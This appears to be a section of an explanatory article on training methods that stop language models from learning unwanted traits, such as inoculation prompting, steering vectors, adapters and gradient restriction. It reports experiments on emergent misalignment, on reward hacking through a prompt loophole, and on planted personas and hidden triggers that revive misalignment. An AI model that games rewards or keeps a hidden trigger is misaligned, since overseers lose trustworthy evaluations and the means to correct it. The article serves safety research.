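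The method can also block traits that developers want. Wichers and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 mini on answers that were both playful and brief. When they requested brevity during training, the model learned almost all the playfulness and almost none of the brevity. But when the answers were empathetic and playful, requesting playfulness also stopped the model from learning empathy, which the request didn't target. Playful answers tend to be empathetic, so requesting playfulness had already produced some empathy.

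Both papers studied imitation of fixed answers. For reinforcement learning, *Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan and colleagues, 2026) cites a result that inoculation reduced emergent misalignment from reward hacking by 75 to 90 per cent in Anthropic's production training. It also lists the drawback that the request can shift the model's exploration towards the bad behaviour. In imitation, any request that makes the behaviour more likely weakens the push to learn it. But in reinforcement learning, a request that raises the rate of cheating, p, from 2 to 50 per cent raises the factor p(1 − p) in the policy gradient from 0.02 to 0.25, and could teach the model a cheat it would rarely have found without the request. The factor falls back to 0.02 only when the model cheats 98 per cent of the time.

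### When the cue comes back

In the worked example, restoring the request after training returns the score to 4, so a model that behaves well without the request should misbehave with it. *Conditional misalignment* reports that quite different prompts can have the same effect. After training on insecure code under the "malicious, evil assistant" request, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers under harmless instructions such as "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI". These instructions had no such effect on the original model or on one trained on secure code.

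In another experiment, the researchers mixed 90 answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography with about 3,000 ordinary examples. A model trained on this data without inoculation gave its name as Hitler 31 per cent of the time when the question used a distinctive format from training. The researchers then inoculated ten models by training them under the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". When tested without the instruction, four of these models never gave the name and three gave it at most 1 per cent of the time. Restoring the instruction raised the rate to nearly 100 per cent, and even "Never adopt any unexpected characters" often brought the name back. Training under a differently worded instruction suppressed the persona in every run, and only close variants of that instruction brought it back.

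The formula explains why the original request revives a trait, but not why the opposite request does too. A model may tie what it learns to surface features of a fixed training prompt, including its wording and structure. This cannot fully explain why inoculation works, because Wichers and colleagues found that unrelated instructions, such as one against writing C#, protected models much less than relevant requests did.

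Training a model on its own answers reduces the problem but does not solve it. In one test, GPT-4.1 was trained to give obviously false answers to trivia questions, using prompts that requested them. When the same request was added to other questions, the model gave misaligned answers 11.6 per cent of the time if trained on its own answers and 21.6 per cent if trained on another model's. Prompts similar or opposite to the request no longer triggered misalignment in the version trained on its own answers. In another comparison, training on their own answers helped DeepSeek-V3.1 but not Qwen3-32B.

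The educational insecure code seemed safe in earlier tests but later showed the same weakness. GPT-4.1 trained on it gave misaligned answers 7.1 per cent of the time when the test prompt mentioned preparing materials for a class. Diluting bad data with good data can hide misalignment too. GPT-4o trained on a mixture of 90 per cent insecure code and 10 per cent ordinary conversation gave misaligned answers to the usual questions less than 0.4 per cent of the time, but 25 per cent of the time when the prompt asked for answers in a coding template.

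### Supplying the trait inside the network

Preventative steering, which *Persona Vectors* (2025) introduced, supplies the trait through the model's activations instead of its prompt. *Shifting the Gradient* (2026) describes the procedure:

1. Instruct a language model to show the trait, such as malice, while it answers questions that tend to bring the trait out. Keep the answers that a second model judges to show it, and collect answers without the trait in the same way.
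2. Run the model that is to be trained on both sets, average its activations over each set, and subtract one average from the other. The difference is a vector for the trait.
3. Add this vector to the activations of a middle layer throughout fine-tuning.
4. Leave the vector out when training ends.

If the vector already pushes the output towards the training answers, the remaining error is smaller, and so is the gradient on weights that would otherwise supply the trait. In the persona experiments described earlier, removing the trait's directions from the activations also prevented broad misalignment. Removal cuts the path from the trait to the output, so strengthening the trait could not reduce the error. The effects of adding and removing a direction both fit the view that training strengthens a feature to the extent that doing so would improve performance on the training data.

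*Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (2026) audited steering during training and found that it only partly suppressed unwanted traits, although the models' answers stayed coherent. Without steering, fine-tuning on data that showed these traits raised their expression from 4–34 per cent to 89–100 per cent. Steering the original models after training, with no bad data to counteract, kept expression below 6 per cent, but coherence fell to 40 per cent in one case. The audit also found that trait vectors may overlap with the features that make a model refuse harmful requests. Steering improved safety in most cases, but not for one trait in a Llama model. Each result came from a single run.

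A model can give coherent answers without having learned everything its developers wanted, so Riché and colleagues measured wanted and unwanted traits separately in nine setups. They compared steering with inoculation prompting and with their own method, the inoculation adapter, which is a small set of extra weights. Developers first train the adapter to learn only the unwanted trait, then freeze it and keep it attached while a second adapter learns the task, and finally discard it. The basic version suppressed the unwanted trait strongly but retained less of the wanted one than steering or prompting did. A version that learned when to apply the frozen adapter retained about as much of the wanted trait as steering and suppressed more of the unwanted one, but the results were too uncertain to establish how much better it was. Three of the paper's four authors had also helped to introduce inoculation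 prompting, so other teams need to confirm the comparison.

In the control experiments, a frozen adapter with random weights of the same overall size had about as little effect as attaching no adapter, so the protection does not come from merely disturbing the network during training. An adapter that carried an unrelated trait gave some protection in several setups, but much less than one that carried the relevant trait.

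Adapters can also work where requests fail because the model can't or won't comply. In one setup, every training answer was in French and encoded with a cipher that the model could not write on request. Asking for the cipher did not stop the model from learning it. With the adapters, the model learned to answer in French but did not reliably learn the cipher. Steering succeeded in two of the three such setups.

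Riché and colleagues also found no new triggers left by the basic adapter. They tried prompts that negated the inoculation request, copied its structure or shared its key words, and then had an automated auditor search for others. The adapter method may leave fewer hidden triggers because a user can type something that resembles an old prompt but cannot reattach discarded weights. The most elaborate version, which also adjusted the adapter that learned the task, left visible triggers in two of three setups.

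### Restricting the gradient

Removing the persona directions from each gradient step had no effect in the earlier experiment. Trusted-direction gradient alignment reverses the restriction by permitting only a few directions. Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, first train briefly on clean examples. For each weight matrix, they split the resulting change into independent directions, ordered by size, with a method called singular value decomposition. They keep the K largest output directions, which form the columns of a matrix U. During reinforcement learning, they replace each gradient G with

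G′ = U Λ Uᵀ G

Uᵀ measures how much of the gradient lies along each trusted direction, and Λ multiplies each part by that direction's share of the clean change. Suppose two trusted directions have shares of 0.75 and 0.25, and the gradient has a size of 4 along each of them and along an untrusted direction. The three parts become 3, 1 and 0.

The method was tested on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, using 24,379 maths problems with a loophole in the prompt that let the model earn reward without solving the problem. The true reward in the table comes from evaluations without the loophole.

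| Training | Highest true reward | After one pass through the data | After two passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 0.505 | 0.190 | 0.00 |
| One trusted direction | 0.522 | 0.516 | 0.514 |
| Five trusted directions | 0.530 | 0.518 | 0.529 |
| Ten trusted directions | 0.541 | 0.532 | 0.510 |

Two other methods, which penalise large gradients or favour solutions that tolerate small weight changes, also ended at zero after two passes. Ordinary training was exploiting the loophole heavily within about 50 steps. With one trusted direction, the model did not reach that point in 400 steps, but with five or ten it did at about step 200. If the stated batch size counts sampled answers, two passes take about 190 steps, so the table stops just before the protection from five or ten directions fails.

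The restriction covers each matrix's output directions but not the inputs that activate them, so a permitted direction that helps the model state an answer could come to respond to the loophole. Deng and colleagues call the study preliminary. Their comparisons do not include an equally large set of random directions, so it is unclear how much of the delay came from choosing clean directions rather than from restricting learning in general.

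Dominant directions are not always the ones a developer wants. In the thesis *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, Yunis (2026) uses projected gradient descent to steer training away from them over several rounds, so that a network has to learn features it would otherwise neglect. In image experiments, the middle layers of networks from later rounds held more information about photographs from CIFAR, a standard image collection, than those of networks from early rounds. Yunis claims success against misleading correlations only in simple settings. On unfamiliar data, a combination of several networks produced this way did no better than a combination of ordinary networks trained from different random starting points.

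Gradient routing controls where a network learns something instead of trying to prevent the learning. In *Gradient Routing*, Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) multiply the gradient from each piece of data by a mask, which has a separate value for each part of the network. A mask value of zero stops that data from changing a weight, although the weight still contributes to the output. A developer could let examples of a dangerous skill update only one block of weights, then delete that block after training. Cloud and colleagues used the method to remove capabilities in this way, to divide a network's internal features into interpretable parts, and to separate the modules behind different behaviours in a reinforcement learning agent.

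Routing worked even with labels on only a limited part of the data, probably because the chosen block, once it has learned the skill, also responds to unlabelled examples of it. Gradient starvation would then keep the rest of the network from learning the same skill.

### What developers must know in advance

| Method | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Inoculation prompting | A description of the unwanted trait that the model can follow |
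| Preventative steering | Answers with and without the trait |
| Inoculation adapter | Examples of the trait, which can come from unrelated tasks |
| Trusted-direction alignment | A small set of clean examples of the task |
| Projection away from dominant directions | Only the geometry of the weights |
| Gradient routing | Labels for some of the data and a choice of weights to hold what they teach |

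It can be hard to know the unwanted trait in advance. Tan and colleagues caused emergent misalignment with training data that expressed only harmless but odd tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. The "malicious, evil assistant" request reduced the misalignment, but a developer who read the data would have had little reason to add it. The same request did little when the insecure code appeared only alongside a secret trigger. In that case, the request had to mention that an unusual token triggered the bad behaviour, but it did not have to name the token.

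With clean examples, developers don't need to predict the trait, but someone must be able to recognise a correct solution, and developers often use a proxy reward because that is difficult. Methods that use only geometry don't require this judgement, so they cannot tell an intended feature from a shortcut. If the intended feature is the dominant one, steering away from it could make the network worse. Similarly, which optimiser did better in the digit experiments depended on how bright the misleading pixel was. Choosing training levels by minimax regret also doesn't require developers to name the proxy goal, but it does require a correct reward.
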